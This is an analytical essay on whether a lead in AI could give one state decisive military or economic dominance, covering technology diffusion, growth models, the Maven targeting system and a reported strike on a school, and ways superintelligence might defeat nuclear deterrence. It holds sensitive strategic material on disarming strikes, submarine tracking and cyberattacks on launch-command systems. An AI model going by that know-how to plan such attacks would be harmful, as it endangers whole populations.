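Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, apply the theory to armed forces and test it on the case of electricity. They expect a general-purpose technology to affect military power slowly, both through many small improvements and by raising the output of the factories that supply the armed forces. They also expect it to favour states with a strong civilian industry in the technology, because armed forces depend on civilian firms for engineers and equipment.

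Factories were slow to benefit from electricity. Industrial dynamos appeared in the 1870s, but electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the horsepower in American manufacturing in 1899. Their share reached 55 percent in 1919, and productivity surged only in the 1920s. Replacing a steam engine with one big electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

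Armed forces took about as long. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the British fleet had wireless telegraphs by 1900, but the German air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. Radar also goes back to Hertz's work but became important only in the Second World War.

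Searchlights, telephones, centrally aimed guns and codebreaking together changed how navies fought. Between 1889 and 1911, magazines had instead predicted engines that would electrocute soldiers and rays that would blow up distant ammunition stores. The rays never appeared. Bradley Fiske, the officer who did most to electrify the US Navy, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

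To test whether civilian industry made the difference, Ding and Dafoe compare Britain with Russia. The Russian army sponsored research, trained scientists and was the country's largest buyer of electrical equipment, but Russia had no leading electrical company and few electricians. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had just 25 telephones. The Germans could read Russian marching orders sent by radio and took about 100,000 prisoners. Russia's general backwardness could also explain this, so Ding and Dafoe also look at submarines, which needed only a small group of specialists. Russia came much closer to matching Britain in submarines, with 18 modern boats before the war. The comparison is useful, but it covers only two countries and two technologies.

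Ding and Dafoe expect AI's largest military effects around the 2050s if it follows the same timetable as electricity, counting from the deep-learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s. They acknowledge that AI, unlike electricity, can act autonomously, and that newer technologies may be spreading faster than older ones.

The same history also includes a narrow use that spread quickly, although the broad change took half a century. Russian operators jammed Japanese naval radio in 1904, only sixteen years after Hertz's demonstration of radio waves and four years after the British fleet adopted wireless. A state will therefore probably wait a long time for AI to improve all its forces, but it might not wait long for a single capability, such as breaking into an enemy's command networks.

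### Decisions that a better design leaves open

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon imagines an AGI with a brilliant design for drone swarms. Someone still has to make a thousand small policy decisions to build the factories and set up the production lines, and the armed forces have to make thousands more before units can use the drones. The people making these decisions want different things and know things they don't share. For example, an air force general may expect the drones to replace his pilots, and a contractor may hide how late its factory is running. Fearon thinks greater intelligence can't remove this difficulty, because some of the information is private and some of the disagreements are about who should gain.

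Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a related argument about the whole economy in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). Kapoor and Narayanan are known for the view that AI is a "normal technology", and in 2025 they expected it to take decades to transform the economy. In the newer essay, the three call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, though they don't assume that superintelligence will follow. But they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. Like Ord, they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended tasks.

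The essay's argument no longer depends on AI progress being slow, but it could be wrong if AI systems took over the organisational work.

### Replacing the slow steps

Proponents of racing reply that past technologies spread slowly because people were slow to adapt, and that AI could replace those people. Electrification had to wait while colleges trained a generation of engineers. Once an AI can do an engineer's job, copies of it can work in every factory without further training, as soon as there are enough chips to run them. The AI could redesign the factory, write the control software and teach the remaining workers. Electrification also needed people to invent complementary machines, such as better motors and turbines, whereas AI could invent the ones it needs. If existing firms refused to change, new firms staffed mostly by AI could compete with them.

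The reply is strong for work done on computers and weaker for physical work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that military strength depends largely on large numbers of weapons such as drones, and that robotics has progressed comparatively slowly. Until robots improve, AI could direct human workers through headsets or phones, telling an untrained person exactly how to assemble a part. This would raise output, but the number of workers would still limit it.

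Capable robots could remove that limit. They could work in factories, and some of those factories could make more robots, which would build more factories. This process would be an industrial explosion, the physical counterpart of an intelligence explosion. The size of a leading country's advantage would then depend on how long the stock of robots and machines takes to double. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) estimates a doubling time of about one year for physical capital just after AGI. At that rate, a country six months ahead would have only 1.4 times as many robots as an otherwise equal rival, and a country one year ahead would have twice as many. If the doubling time fell to a month, a country six months ahead would have 64 times as many.

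The same analysis includes an extreme case in which a single company tries to outgrow the world. If the company starts with $1 trillion of productive physical capital and doubles it every month, it has $512 trillion after nine months, which is more than the world's roughly $400 trillion. If the capital doubles every year instead, the same growth takes nine years, and the company would probably have lost its lead in AI long before then. Forethought would bet against monthly doubling immediately after AGI, but considers it more plausible after a software intelligence explosion, when much better AI could design much better robots.

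The reply is weakest where people have the skill to change but don't want to. Even if an AI had installed radios on every American warship in 1900, it could not have made the captains accept orders from shore. A government that is frightened enough can overrule such people. Ding and Dafoe record that Britain had 154 aeroplanes in August 1914 and was building 30,000 a year by the end of the war. Human managers achieved that in four years, and AI could presumably help a government do it faster. The diffusion objection is therefore more convincing for a peacetime economy than for a state that believes its survival is at stake. But a mobilisation on that scale would be visible to rivals, who could start their own.

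### When a head start in growth compounds

Rapid growth seems to make even a short head start decisive. If two economies start at the same size, and one grows at 30 percent a year because it has AGI while the other grows at 3 percent, then after ten years the first will produce 13.8 times its original output and the second 1.34 times. The first will then be about ten times larger than the second.

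But this assumes that the second country gets AGI ten years later. If it gets AGI after one year and then also grows at 30 percent a year, the leader's economy will be 1.30/1.03 times as large, or 26 percent larger, and will stay 26 percent larger as long as both keep growing at that rate. With a delay of three years, the leader's economy would be about twice as large, and with a delay of five years, 3.2 times as large.

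Coefficient Giving, a grantmaking organisation, published a model of the same effect in poor countries and compares it to a bicycle race. When riders reach a downhill stretch, the leader speeds up first, so a fixed gap in time becomes a larger gap in distance. The distance stops growing once both riders are on the same slope. In the model's central scenario, slow adoption leaves average incomes in the developing world at about a fifth of what they would have been with no lag.

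A short delay compounds only if growth keeps accelerating or the leader keeps the follower out. Forethought models the first possibility with an economy whose growth rate rises in proportion to its size, on the reasoning that AGI lets a country turn output directly into more workers, which produce more output. Output at time t is Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the starting output and k sets the speed of growth. The table starts when the follower gets AGI, with the leader's economy 26 percent larger. In the last column, the follower initially grows at 30 percent a year and the leader, because it is larger, at about 38 percent.

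| Time since the follower got AGI | Leader's relative size, both growing at 30 percent | Leader's relative size, growth rising with size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 1 year | 1.26 | 1.42 |
| 2 years | 1.26 | 2.1 |
| 2.5 years | 1.26 | 5.9 |

Shortly afterwards the formula gives the leader infinite output, which is impossible, so it can describe only part of the path. The advantage also becomes large only when growth is extremely fast, and Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth much. RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* simulates an economy in which AI agents work autonomously and one in which AI is only a tool for people. The agents add an average of 3.8 percentage points to annual growth, with a median of 2.6. Even these figures assume that AI deployment succeeds without major transition costs, but diffusion theorists expect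 such costs.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world

Forethought asks whether the leading country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through growth alone, without attacking anyone. Its basic argument, to which it then adds conditions, is that with accelerating growth the largest economy grows fastest, until it produces more than 99 percent of world output.

The first comes from trade. Countries that trade freely grow more like one economy, so the United States, with about 25 percent of world output, could not outgrow a bloc containing the other 75 percent unless it first reached more than half of world output. If American output grew at 30 percent a year while the rest of the world grew at 3 percent, the American share would rise from 25 percent to just under 30 percent in the first year and take almost five years to pass 50 percent. A lead of months is therefore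 far too short to pass 50 percent, unless growth is much faster than 30 percent.

Forethought considers it plausible that the United States could reach about 70 percent of world output, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. (Forethought presumably multiplies the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's by eight, since multiplying America's 25 percent share by eight would give more than 100 percent.) This precedent is weak, because on the economist Angus Maddison's widely used estimates, Britain's share rose eightfold only if one starts around 1500. It roughly tripled between 1700 and 1870, to only about 9 percent. A bloc is a more realistic candidate, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

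The country or bloc must also be willing to give up trade. No country makes everything it needs, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what the Dutch company ASML knows before it could produce advanced chips alone. In Forethought's scenario, a sudden break might cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level. If the leader's economy doubles every year or faster, it would recover quickly. The leader could also separate gradually, or use the threat of a break to negotiate better terms.

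The hardest condition for the leader to meet is stopping its technology from spreading, because AI workers are most useful alongside factories, machines and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. American companies would compete to sell AI services to German manufacturers, for instance, and the AI would show German workers how to build robots in German factories. Germany would then own much of the new industry and could tax it. Washington could ban such sales, but that would sacrifice a great deal of revenue, and German manufacturers might turn to Chinese AI instead.

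A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects secrecy to become easier, because human employees will know nothing worth leaking once AI systems do all the sensitive research, and because a leader deep into an intelligence explosion would be much harder to hack. On this view, even a small nation could outgrow the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. The argument is good for research secrets but weaker for products, since a buyer can take a robot apart and learn from it.

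Forethought concludes tentatively that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. It thinks the most likely route is for the United States and its allies to extend their export controls to outgrow authoritarian states. A small group that seized power in the United States might also try to outgrow the rest of the world. Members of a bloc might hesitate, because if 51 countries can leave 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25.

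Space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that briefly made up 90 percent of the world economy could claim most of the remaining solar energy and keep its position after others had caught up technologically. But this would require industry in space, which would take much longer to build than a lead of a year or two would allow.

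### Leads that grow without an intelligence explosion

The RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models how an early lead might grow even as knowledge spreads. In the model, a leader and a follower differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much computing hardware they have. Developers learn from wider use how to improve the AI, better AI encourages wider use, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Imitation and other forces close the gaps.

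Suppose, for illustration, that hardware is plentiful and that the gaps in quality and use would each shrink by 10 percent a year on their own. Suppose also that each point of either gap adds 0.08 points a year to the other. Both gaps then shrink, because each loses more than it gains from the other. If each point adds 0.12 points instead, both gaps grow, but only by about 2 percent a year, so they take 35 years to double. If it adds 0.5 points, they grow by about 40 percent a year. An advantage can therefore reinforce itself and still grow much too slowly to matter in a contest over the next few years.

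Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions. Early leads faded in some, while in others modest leads grew until the leader's income was a hundred times the follower's. The follower did much better if it responded while the gap was small. It could often delay or avoid being dominated when the leader's advantage came from accumulated use and investment, but could do little once an intelligence explosion was driving the gap.

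The model gives a country some reason not to fall far behind, even if the country doubts that an intelligence explosion will happen. But the model assumes that AGI can replace human labour perfectly and that countries can deploy it reliably. The first assumption removes some of the obstacles that Ding thinks are most important, though the model does allow adoption to take time.

### Hacking, planning and drones

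Some of the ways AI could improve conventional forces, such as hacking and planning, need almost no production. An AI that got into an enemy's radar, supply and communication systems could make its own side's existing aircraft and ships much more effective within days. Fearon agrees that a state could greatly strengthen its conventional operations in the short run if it could disable an enemy's command systems and find every intruder in its own. But if both sides can hack each other, he expects that neither will know whether its own systems will work, which gives both a reason to avoid starting a complex operation.

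The most detailed evidence on planning comes from Maven, a system for finding and selecting targets. The Pentagon began it in 2017, and Palantir now supplies it. In 2024 Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported that, with Maven, about 20 people in an American army corps did targeting work that had taken more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps had practised with the system in regular exercises for years, as diffusion theory would predict.

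The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Palantir's Maven software helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and excessive reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir said there is no evidence its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike.

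Maven took nine years to go from a Pentagon memo to use in a major war, much less than the half-century electricity took, but it was one application and didn't transform the whole force. It also sped up only part of the work. If officials are right about Minab, the system could choose targets faster than people updated the information about them. Given a recent picture, a better model might have noticed that a building had become a school, but the warning would have helped only if officers had time to act on it. A more cautious force would check more and strike fewer targets, losing some of the speed.

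Planning also can't replace ammunition. A force that strikes 1,000 targets a day needs at least 30,000 weapons a month. Lockheed Martin made about 600 of its most advanced Patriot interceptors in 2025 and has agreed with the Pentagon to raise capacity to 2,000 a year within seven years. AI might shorten this by designing simpler missiles or finding better suppliers, but the suppliers would still have to build and test new production lines. Fearon suspects that the most important military benefit of AGI may therefore go to whichever state uses it to make its defence industry radically more efficient.

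Drones are easier to produce. Ukraine builds millions a year, many with Chinese parts, and has used them to hold back a larger army. Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it take Nagorno-Karabakh from Armenian forces. Fearon expects that the first states to exploit AGI on the battlefield will make gains of about this size, seizing or holding limited territory. If China were first, better targeting could help it disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Fearon guesses that once several states have the same AI, it will favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground where sensors and drones can find them.

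A leader in AI might therefore gain a large conventional advantage within months if hacking and planning are enough, but would probably need years if it has to replace its weapons. Neither route requires it to transform its whole economy. But this advantage would only be subnuclear dominance.

### What the United States and China could gain or lose

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) offers a framework for how AGI might increase or reduce the geopolitical power and influence of the United States or China. Diffusion could help either country, since each is strong where the other is weak.

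The United States has far more computing power than China. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, puts the US share of the world's AI computing clusters at about 75 percent in May 2025, against 15 percent for China. The United States could therefore run many more AI systems as engineers, analysts and hackers, which would help most in work that needs few factories. But private companies own the best models, and the government can come into conflict with them. Segal notes that the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, while Anthropic's model Claude was supporting Pentagon operations in Iran.

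China has more factories than the United States and many more industrial robots. According to the International Federation of Robotics, China installed about 295,000 robots in 2024 and the United States about 34,000. China had roughly two million in operation, five times as many as the United States. If an industrial explosion doubled each country's stock every year, it would have to begin 2.3 years earlier in the United States for the American stock to match China's. These counts are a poor guide to who would build the first general-purpose robots, because most of today's robots are fixed arms. Japan, South Korea and Germany also have more than a million robots between them that could help the American side. Still, if the United States were six months ahead in software, it could easily have fewer machines able to use it.

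China's government also has a policy of moving civilian technology quickly into its armed forces, which Segal describes as a comprehensive plan developed over the past decade. It is less clear how well the policy works. In 2023, Ding judged China much weaker at spreading new technologies through its economy than at inventing them.

Countries such as India, Japan and South Korea hope that using AI widely will matter as much as inventing it. Segal warns that if AI can rapidly improve itself, and the best models keep needing enormous amounts of power and capital, these countries may never catch up. For them, access to a foreign frontier model could become as important as access to oil, and the country that supplies the model could demand a great deal in return.

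## Whether superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence

To turn subnuclear dominance into a strategic monopoly, a leader in AI would have to take away its rivals' secure second strike, their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack. The United States protects its second strike by spreading weapons across underground silos, submarines and bombers. Russia and China also put missiles on trucks. An attacker would have to destroy nearly all of a rival's weapons at almost the same moment, because any that survived could hit the attacker's cities within the hour.

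In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon explains why this ability matters more than the size of an army. He borrows the strategist Thomas Schelling's point that nuclear weapons let a state devastate an enemy's population without first defeating its armed forces. Before 1945, a country's safety from invasion depended on how many soldiers, tanks and aircraft it and its allies could field, and therefore on wealth. Now a poor country with a few well-hidden bombs can deter a rich one from invading.

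Fearon's example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and 7 percent of America's. The United States has thousands more warheads, yet it can't safely invade, and its superiority hasn't made Kim Jong Un give up his weapons. The example is imperfect because nobody invaded North Korea in the half-century before its first nuclear test in 2006. During that time it relied on an alliance with China and on artillery within range of Seoul, though the bomb has since made it less dependent on either.

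Fearon compares conventional war between great powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. A serious conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war or by using a few nuclear weapons. A country that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid. If the United States and China fought over Taiwan, better drones would help the side that had them, but the side more willing to risk its cities might still win.

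A state can escape the auction only if it can destroy its rival's nuclear forces before they launch, stop nearly everything they launch, or do enough of both. Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to make either possible. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the technology-policy think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) that a large lead in AI could make both possible by the mid-2030s. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026 that even a very large advantage in AI won't necessarily let one state dominate its nuclear-armed rivals while deterrence lasts, but that it might without deterrence.

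### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose a country has 200 nuclear weapons, and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is 0.99^200, or about 13 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of destroying all of them, the attacker would need about a 99.97 percent chance of destroying each one, which allows roughly one failure in 4,000 attempts.

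| Chance of destroying each weapon | Chance of destroying all 200 | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.004% | 10 |
| 0.99 | 13% | 2 |
| 0.999 | 82% | 0.2 |
| 0.99974 | 95% | 0.05 |

A larger arsenal makes the task harder. With 600 separate targets and the same 99 percent chance of destroying each one, the attacker would destroy them all only about once in 400 attempts. The Atlantic Council's *Nuclear Priorities for the Trump Administration* (2026) cites a Defense Department estimate that China will probably match the United States in deployable warheads by the mid-2030s. The number of targets will grow more slowly than the number of warheads, because one missile can carry several warheads and one submarine carries many missiles.

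In reality the attempts would not be independent. Suppose the attacker has a 50 percent chance of cutting the link that carries launch orders, and no weapon can launch without it. The chance of avoiding retaliation then rises from 13 to about 57 percent, even though the attacker is no better at destroying weapons. But the attacker's own systems can also fail together. If there is a 10 percent chance that a flaw in the targeting software ruins the operation, a plan that would otherwise have a 95 percent chance of success has only about an 86 percent chance. If the flaw does ruin the operation, the defender keeps most of its arsenal instead of one or two weapons. A defender can also arrange its forces so that one failure by the attacker causes others, for instance by having every crew launch as soon as sensors report the first explosion.

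An attacker might accept a few losses. If it has a 99 percent chance of destroying each of the 200 weapons, there is a 68 percent chance that no more than two survive and a 98 percent chance that no more than five do. Pimpale suggests in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that authoritarian governments and countries already at war may be more willing to lose a city or two. But one warhead can kill hundreds of thousands of people, and Aschenbrenner claims in *Situational Awareness* that the leader could disarm its rival "without taking significant casualties". By that standard, even two surviving weapons would be too many unless missile defenses intercepted them.

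The attacker would also have to know its odds of success. Nobody can rehearse an attack on another country's entire nuclear force, so a figure like 0.9997 would have to come from simulations. Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the chance that thousands of untested steps would all work. A very capable AI might correctly predict that the attack would succeed, but a president would have to trust that prediction without much evidence.

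### Vulnerability before AI

Deterrence has sometimes been weaker than Fearon's account suggests. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better technology was making nuclear arsenals easier to destroy, because accurate missiles can destroy hardened silos and better sensors can find hidden weapons. In 2006 they had modelled a surprise American attack on Russia and concluded that it could well destroy every long-range Russian nuclear weapon. Pimpale considers several of their assumptions optimistic, but he gives similar examples from the Cold War. A secret American study in 1983 found that, on generous assumptions, the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos, and the US Navy was able to track almost all Soviet missile submarines.

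According to the same study, an attacker would do best to strike in peacetime, when Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, their bombers on runways, and most of their missile submarines in port. Only the few submarines at sea are hard to find, though the attacker must still hit all the other weapons before they can be launched. Suppose 190 of 200 weapons are in known places and each has a 99.99 percent chance of being destroyed, while the other ten are hidden and each has a 95 percent chance. The chance of destroying all 200 is then about 59 percent, and almost all the risk of failure comes from the ten hidden weapons.

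Accuracy also reduces the number of people an attack would kill. Cold War planners used large warheads because their missiles often missed, and the fallout would have killed millions. Pimpale estimates that missiles accurate to within metres could use very small warheads and keep the death toll in the tens of thousands. A lower death toll might make a government more willing to attack, even if its chance of success had not changed.

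A defender can undo much of the attacker's peacetime advantage by raising its alert level, which puts its launchers on the road and more of its submarines at sea. The attacker then needs the tracking abilities that Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to provide.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

A moving submarine can leave a faint wake on the surface, which radar satellites can detect in some conditions. Satellite lasers at certain frequencies can reveal submarines down to about 200 metres, even stationary ones. Pimpale imagines a dense constellation of both kinds of satellite, with underwater drones to follow each submarine the satellites find. Seabed sensors could help at narrow passages. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* gives the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain as an example.

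Lasers need clear weather to find submarines, and a slow submarine leaves less of a wake. The ocean's size also makes false alarms a problem. If a system checks all 360 million square kilometres, one at a time, and raises a false alarm once in a million checks, each sweep produces 360 false contacts along with a handful of real submarines. Searching only the South China Sea, where analysts think China's missile submarines mostly patrol, would reduce this to three or four. China's submarines are therefore more exposed than American ones, which have two oceans to hide in. Fearon relays a suggestion that a country worried about transparent oceans could keep submarines in a deep lake, such as Superior or Baikal, where enemy ships can't hunt them, although satellites would have far less water to search there.

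Mobile launchers are easier to see than submarines but can move while a missile is on its way. A truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour can be anywhere within 6.7 kilometres of its last known position after ten minutes, an area of about 140 square kilometres. Geist and Lohn (2018) modelled this problem at RAND in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* and found that an attacker whose missiles take ten minutes to arrive would need three 475-kiloton warheads to be confident of destroying one launcher, even after locating it perfectly. With cruise missiles fired from nearby, the attacker would need only one or two warheads, but would have to move the missiles close to the launchers, and the defender would probably see them coming. Weapons that receive new coordinates in flight would also help the attacker, as long as the link to them works.

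Edward Geist of RAND argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that the sensor fusion needed for a disarming strike, which means combining readings from many sensors into one picture, may be beyond any computer, even a quantum one. Each reading might come from a launcher, a lorry, a decoy or nothing at all, so the number of possible explanations grows quickly. If sensors see 20 identical vehicles twice, there are about 2.4 × 10^18 ways to match the first set of sightings to the second. In *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), Geist and Alvin Moon look more generally at the limits that physics and computational complexity impose on any intelligence.

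The argument from complexity is weaker than it first appears, because hard problems often have good approximate solutions. A tracking system can immediately discard most possible matches between sightings because they would require a lorry to move impossibly fast, such as 100 kilometres in a minute. Geist's point about missing information is stronger. If a launcher in one tunnel and a decoy in another give off the same signals, a superintelligence can't tell them apart any better than a person can. It has to collect more data or attack both.

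Defenders can also use AI to mislead the sensors. Geist calls systems that do this "fog-of-war machines", and a review of his book in Insight Turkey says they combine deepfakes, false signals and radar deception. Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, argued that misdirection was already preventing American forces from seeing everything on a battlefield, as they had long hoped to do. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* suggests that underwater drones could imitate the sound and movement of a missile submarine. The Gulf War, which Aschenbrenner uses to show what superior technology can do, supports Geist here. Coalition aircraft flew well over a thousand sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, and a US Air Force survey afterwards could not confirm that they had destroyed a single one.

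The best reply is that an AI several generations ahead might identify any decoy a weaker AI could design. A leader with very cheap weapons could also attack every contact without working out which were real. Both are possible, but the defender knows which contacts are real and needs to hide only a few weapons, while the attacker has to be right about all of them.

### Infiltrating drones

Aschenbrenner imagines millions or billions of mouse-sized drones that slip behind enemy lines, find nuclear weapons and sabotage them. This would be difficult because small drones hold little energy. The Black Hornet, a reconnaissance helicopter used by several armies, weighs about as much as a mouse and can fly for about 25 minutes. Two of China's three new silo fields are more than 1,500 kilometres from the sea. To reach them, drones of this size would need larger vehicles to carry them, or would have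 to travel slowly and recharge on the way. They could damage antennas and cables but not a silo door weighing a hundred tonnes, and they couldn't reach a submarine on patrol.

The more drones an attacker uses, the harder they are to keep secret. If a million drones each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of discovery on a given day, the chance that the defender finds none of them that day is about 0.005 percent. A guard who finds one may not understand what it is, but an alert government would start searching its bases and send its launchers out. It could also seal vents, put nets over equipment and use its own drones to hunt intruders.

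Ukraine showed in June 2025 that infiltration can work on a smaller scale, when its agents smuggled more than a hundred drones deep into Russia in lorries and used them to attack bombers at several air bases. Fearon mentions this raid to show how easily a country might smuggle a nuclear bomb, but it also supports Aschenbrenner's argument. However, the bombers were parked in the open, and the attack left Russia's silos and submarines untouched. Small drones could therefore make a disarming strike easier but still not be enough to carry one out.

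### Mass missile defence

If the leader strikes first, its missile defence only has to stop the weapons that survive. Suppose the first strike destroys each of a rival's 200 weapons with a probability of 0.99, and the defence stops each survivor with a probability of 0.9. Each weapon then has a one in a thousand chance of getting through, and the defence raises the leader's chance of escaping all retaliation from 13 to 82 percent.

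Current defences are much weaker than this. The United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, and Pimpale gives each a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. If the United States fired four at each missile, it could engage 11 missiles, one fewer than a single Chinese missile submarine carries. It would have about a 63 percent chance of stopping all 11, provided that the interceptors failed independently and the enemy used no decoys.

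Aschenbrenner's robot factories would end the shortage of interceptors. To show how well defences can work, he cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies reportedly stopped 99 percent of about 300 missiles and drones. More than half of these were slow drones. Even at 99 percent, three of 300 would get through, and if those three carried nuclear warheads instead of conventional ones, they could destroy three cities rather than damage an air base.

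A balloon shaped like a warhead follows the same path as a real one outside the atmosphere, where there is no air to slow it. Interceptors in orbit could avoid this problem by hitting missiles as they climb, before they release decoys. Pimpale thinks AI could make about 100,000 such interceptors affordable, roughly ten times the number of satellites SpaceX launched for Starlink between 2019 and late 2025. Most of them would be over the wrong part of the earth at any moment, so a defender may need something like a thousand in orbit for every missile that an enemy launches at the same time from the same area, though estimates vary. At that ratio, 100,000 interceptors could stop about a hundred missiles, which might be enough against the missiles left after a successful first strike but not against a large intact arsenal.

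The rival could shoot down satellites to open a gap in the defence, or avoid it altogether. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean by itself. At 100 kilometres an hour it would take more than three days to travel 8,000 kilometres, but it could still destroy a port. Fearon adds that countries that can't keep out drugs might not be able to keep out small nuclear devices either. A superintelligent border service might find them, but the attacker would have to be confident that it had found every one. Smuggling would also be risky for the rival, since the discovery of a hidden bomb could start a war.

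### Disabling command systems

A cyberattack on the chain of command could disable many weapons at once and would be much faster to carry out than any of these projects, so it best fits a lead of months. Aschenbrenner suggests that early superintelligences might shut down older militaries by hacking alone, or use drones to threaten every enemy leader with death.

Goldstein and Salib note in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025) that the weapons themselves use old, simple technology and aren't connected to any network. An attacker would therefore probably target the systems that transmit launch orders. Isolating a computer from the internet doesn't make it safe. The Stuxnet virus, for example, damaged about a thousand Iranian centrifuges that had no internet connection. Fearon proposes stricter isolation, with messages encrypted using random codes printed on paper. If the codes are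 truly random, secret and never reused, no intelligence can break the encryption, because the encrypted message gives no clue to the original. An attacker could still jam the signal, steal the codes or bribe someone who holds them.

Jamming would be enough if the weapons couldn't launch without an order. Britain deals with this by giving each submarine commander a sealed letter from the prime minister, to open if the government appears to have been destroyed. The Soviet Union built Perimetr, which could pass launch authority to officers in the field after an attack. Goldstein and Salib expect frightened governments to go further and build "dead hand" systems that launch automatically unless someone regularly signals them not to. These measures would make it much less useful to stop a government from sending orders, but also make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

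A cyberattack could also target the systems that warn of incoming missiles. Pimpale estimates that leaders need at least 15 minutes to assess a warning and order a response, but missiles from a submarine near the coast can arrive in under ten. False or confusing data could delay the response further while the silos are destroyed. This wouldn't disable a submarine at sea whose commander already has orders. Fearon points out that the effects of a cyberattack are usually temporary, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons before their owner regained control. A cyberattack could therefore make a disarming strike much more effective, but the attacker would probably still need to carry out the strike.

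### Cost and time

Pimpale's main argument is economic. In his illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the country that builds missiles has the advantage. If AI cuts the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's costs stay the same, the advantage reverses. He expects savings on this scale because much of the cost of aerospace products comes from office work. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

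Pimpale's figures support savings smaller than tenfold. At the two launch companies he examines, production accounts for about 31 to 51 percent of spending, and research and administration for the rest. If AI made all the research and administration free, costs would fall by a factor of two to three. To reach a factor of ten, AI would also have to cut production costs by roughly 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale expects some savings there, since production includes office work and overpriced components. If the leader needs a thousand orbiting interceptors for each missile, even interceptors at $100,000 each would cost $100 million per missile. Some real missiles cost more than that, but decoys cost much less.

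Pimpale estimates that a country would need two to five years to prepare a disarming strike after gaining a sufficient lead in AI. That is too long for a country only six months ahead, unless its lead grows or AI makes construction much faster. During those years the rival could build more launchers, dig tunnels and raise its alert level. Pimpale thinks the leader's AI would adapt faster than the rival could, but he acknowledges that tunnels and decoys are quick to build.

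*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, argues that deterrence survived the Cold War partly because technology improved slowly enough for both sides to adjust. If the United States had suddenly acquired modern long-range missiles in the mid-1950s, the Soviet Union would have had only bombers to retaliate with, and no nuclear submarines. This is a good reason not to assume that countermeasures will always arrive in time. The leading country might also hide its preparations, for instance by presenting weapons in orbit as a data centre. But a rival won't surrender to a capability it doesn't know about, so a government that wanted a bloodless victory would have to reveal its advantage and trust that the rival couldn't use that knowledge to defend itself.

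### Arguments from unlimited powers

Someone can answer any countermeasure by supposing that a superintelligence would get around it. Fearon calls this "AGI Calvinball", after the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If an AI can hack the command system, the defender can disconnect the system. If the AI can brainwash the system's operators, Fearon has no reply, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the world's five worst problems. He argues that nobody can plan a sensible policy against an opponent with every power that physics allows.

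Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat that is hard to imagine isn't necessarily improbable. Nobody could have described a virus before modern medicine, but biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. They also suggest that people judging whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

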